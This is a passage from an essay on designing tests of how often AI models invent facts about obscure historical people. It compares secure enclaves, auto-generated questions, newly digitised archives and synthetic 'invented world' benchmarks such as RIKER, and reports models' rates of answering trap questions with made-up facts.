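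Local marking also gives the test 400 markers with different standards. Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of the questions with guesses that it labels as guesses, and the contributors who hold a quarter of the items mark those guesses as wrong. The measured share of wrong answers rises by 5 percentage points, nearly twice the margin of error. Having everyone mark the same 20 practice replies would reduce the problem. Contributors could also publish a hash of each key before the test and reveal one random item for an audit. But nobody else would see the evidence for most of the keys. Central marking is therefore the better default, with local marking for documents whose owners won't allow copies.

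### Keeping the questions from the company as well

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps programs and data encrypted, so even the computer's owner can't read them. The hardware also signs a record of the software it has loaded. After checking this record, a company can send in its model and an evaluator can send in the questions, and only the agreed results come out.

Using an enclave adds little computing time. In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) ran the small model Llama 2 7B on a test in which each answer is one missing word. Each question took 0.0530 seconds on a computer run by a trusted third party and 0.0535 seconds in an enclave. They also tried secure multi-party computation, in which two computers exchange encrypted messages and neither side has to trust special hardware or a third party. This method took 12.3 seconds and about 39 gigabytes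 of traffic per question. At that rate, 2,000 one-word answers would need about 77,000 gigabytes, and full replies from a much larger model would need far more.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of enclaves by staff from Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. They used GPT-2, which was already public, and a five-row dataset in place of confidential material. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the rest of the time went on preparing the evaluation and getting both sides to approve it.

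In August 2026 Google went further with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation group AVERI used unreleased prompts from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. The pilot shows that the method works when both sides have real secrets. But it involved only one company and one of its smaller, older models, and evaluators still can't use an enclave unless the company agrees.

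Hobbyists would probably need a larger body to negotiate for them. NIST has an agreement with OpenMined to research evaluations that protect both developers and data owners. If all ten companies took part, the organisers could reuse items. Four large rounds a year might then need little more than 2,000 items instead of 8,000. The organisers would still have to search for the facts before each round.

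OpenMined's software also lets researchers analyse data that they can't see. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that outside researchers used it in 2023 to analyse viewing figures from the video site Dailymotion. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes a pilot in which an evaluator analysed a model's private training data after learning its format from made-up samples. Similar access could show whether any training document mentions both Averill and Coldwell, which would test the third premise far more directly than a web search. The query would have to stay hidden from the developer because it contains the answer.

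### Questions written automatically from publications

Software can write questions from published sources for a fraction of the cost. Islam and colleagues produced 1,854 multiple-choice problems in machine learning and finance from five textbooks for $515, or 28 cents each. One model builds a chain of reasoning from a chapter, then writes a question whose answer follows from it. Another model checks the reasoning and the wording, and sends faulty questions back to be fixed.

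Experts found three wrong answer keys in a random sample of 100 machine learning problems, and none among 80 in corporate finance or 22 in personal finance. The smallest sample is weak evidence, since finding no errors in 22 problems is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13 per cent. The experts also checked problems that at least one of two leading models had got wrong, because wrong keys should be more common there. Focusing on problems that models get wrong saves time with published facts, but it would save almost none with private ones, since models answer so few of them correctly.

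A multiple-choice test without an "I don't know" option can't measure hallucination, but the format is easy to change. AA-Omniscience already uses automatically written questions with short answers and counts abstentions. This approach is enough to compare what models know about published subjects and how often they guess when they don't know.

### Newly digitised documents

Archives put so many records online that organisers could draw a fresh test from each release without any contributors. They could take one record from each of 2,000 parishes, which would avoid the clustering that comes from asking one person for several items. If the parishes were independent, the margin of error at a rate of 30 per cent would be 2.0 points.

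Each index entry could be checked against the image of the record, which would take 167 hours at five minutes an item. Skipping that check would be risky, because if software misreads a surname, the index will list a villager who never existed.

Newly digitised records are the best alternative to hobbyists' private ones. For a closed-book test, a burial record that went online last week is almost as good as one in the sexton's book, and much easier to gather. The records must have gone online after the model's training data was collected, and the facts must not have appeared anywhere else. Both conditions can be hard to check, because developers don't always disclose when training ended, and a burial in a newly indexed register may have been in a printed history for a century. Each batch also goes out of date quickly, though another soon replaces it.

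### Invented worlds

A tester can also invent the facts before writing the documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) describes a test called RIKER that does this. A program fills a database with fictional people, properties and companies, then uses templates to turn the database into leases, sales reports and staff reviews in which the same people recur. Because the database came first, it contains the answer to every question, and a program can mark replies without a human or another model.

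The models get the documents with the questions. Some questions are traps, to which any specific answer is made up. These are about people who appear in none of the documents, or about details a document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease that doesn't mention pets.

The follow-up, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 models with downloadable weights. The figures below are for about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents, and each comes from the settings that gave the model its best result on that measure.

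| Model | Correct on facts in a single document | Invented an answer to a trap |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.5% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.6% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.2% | 49.5% |

GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at finding facts, but Llama invented answers to trap questions almost 15 times as often. The median model invented answers to about a quarter of the trap questions. This rate usually rose with longer collections. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7 per cent at 32,000 tokens to 70 per cent at 200,000. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested had rates of at least 10 per cent.

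Organisers don't need to keep an invented world secret for long, because they can generate another. When Roig ran four models on four separately generated worlds, the overall accuracy of the two best models varied by only 1.5 percentage points. The weakest model's accuracy varied by 6.1 points, but the model still ranked last on every world.

A test still needs many traps, however little work each one takes. The shortest test in the 2025 study had only about 11, and each model answered them eight times. Qwen3 Next 80B invented answers in 41 per cent of those replies, but in only 7 per cent at its best settings in the larger follow-up. Roig attributes the high figure to the small number of questions. Like a contributor's twentieth item, a repeated question adds little information.

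RIKER measures how models handle documents they are given, so its rates don't show how often a model invents a burial place from memory. The follow-up also covered only English and left out the leading companies' closed models. Roig acknowledges a "reality gap" between synthetic documents and real ones, and treats success on the test as necessary but not sufficient for success in practice. An archive that wants a chatbot to answer questions from its own transcripts would still learn more from a test on synthetic documents than from one based on private records of 2,000 graves.

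### Where private records are still needed

Private records have the clearest advantage when the model being tested can search the web. The model can find a newly digitised burial record online, and it would be right to say that an invented wheelwright never existed. Only a question about a real person missing from published sources can test whether the model searches, finds nothing and correctly says "I found no record of him", or wrongly says that there was no such man.

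Some histories will also never appear in any archive release. A family may have only letters, labelled photographs and notes of what a grandmother said, and a test drawn only from digitised registers would leave that family out.

| Purpose | Cheapest adequate source of questions |
|---|---|
| Comparing models' knowledge of published subjects | Questions written automatically from publications |
| Choosing a chatbot to answer from supplied documents | An invented world |
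| Measuring invention about ordinary villagers without web search | Newly digitised records, with invented villagers as controls |
| Checking what a model with web search says when a real record isn't online | Private records |
| Covering families and subjects that archives have missed | Private records |

An evaluation that needs private records can start with fewer than 2,000. On the assumptions above, 300 items, five from each of 60 contributors, would take about 680 hours and give a margin of error of 7 points at a hallucination rate of 30 per cent. That is too imprecise to rank similar models, but it would reveal a product that regularly tells people their ancestors never existed.
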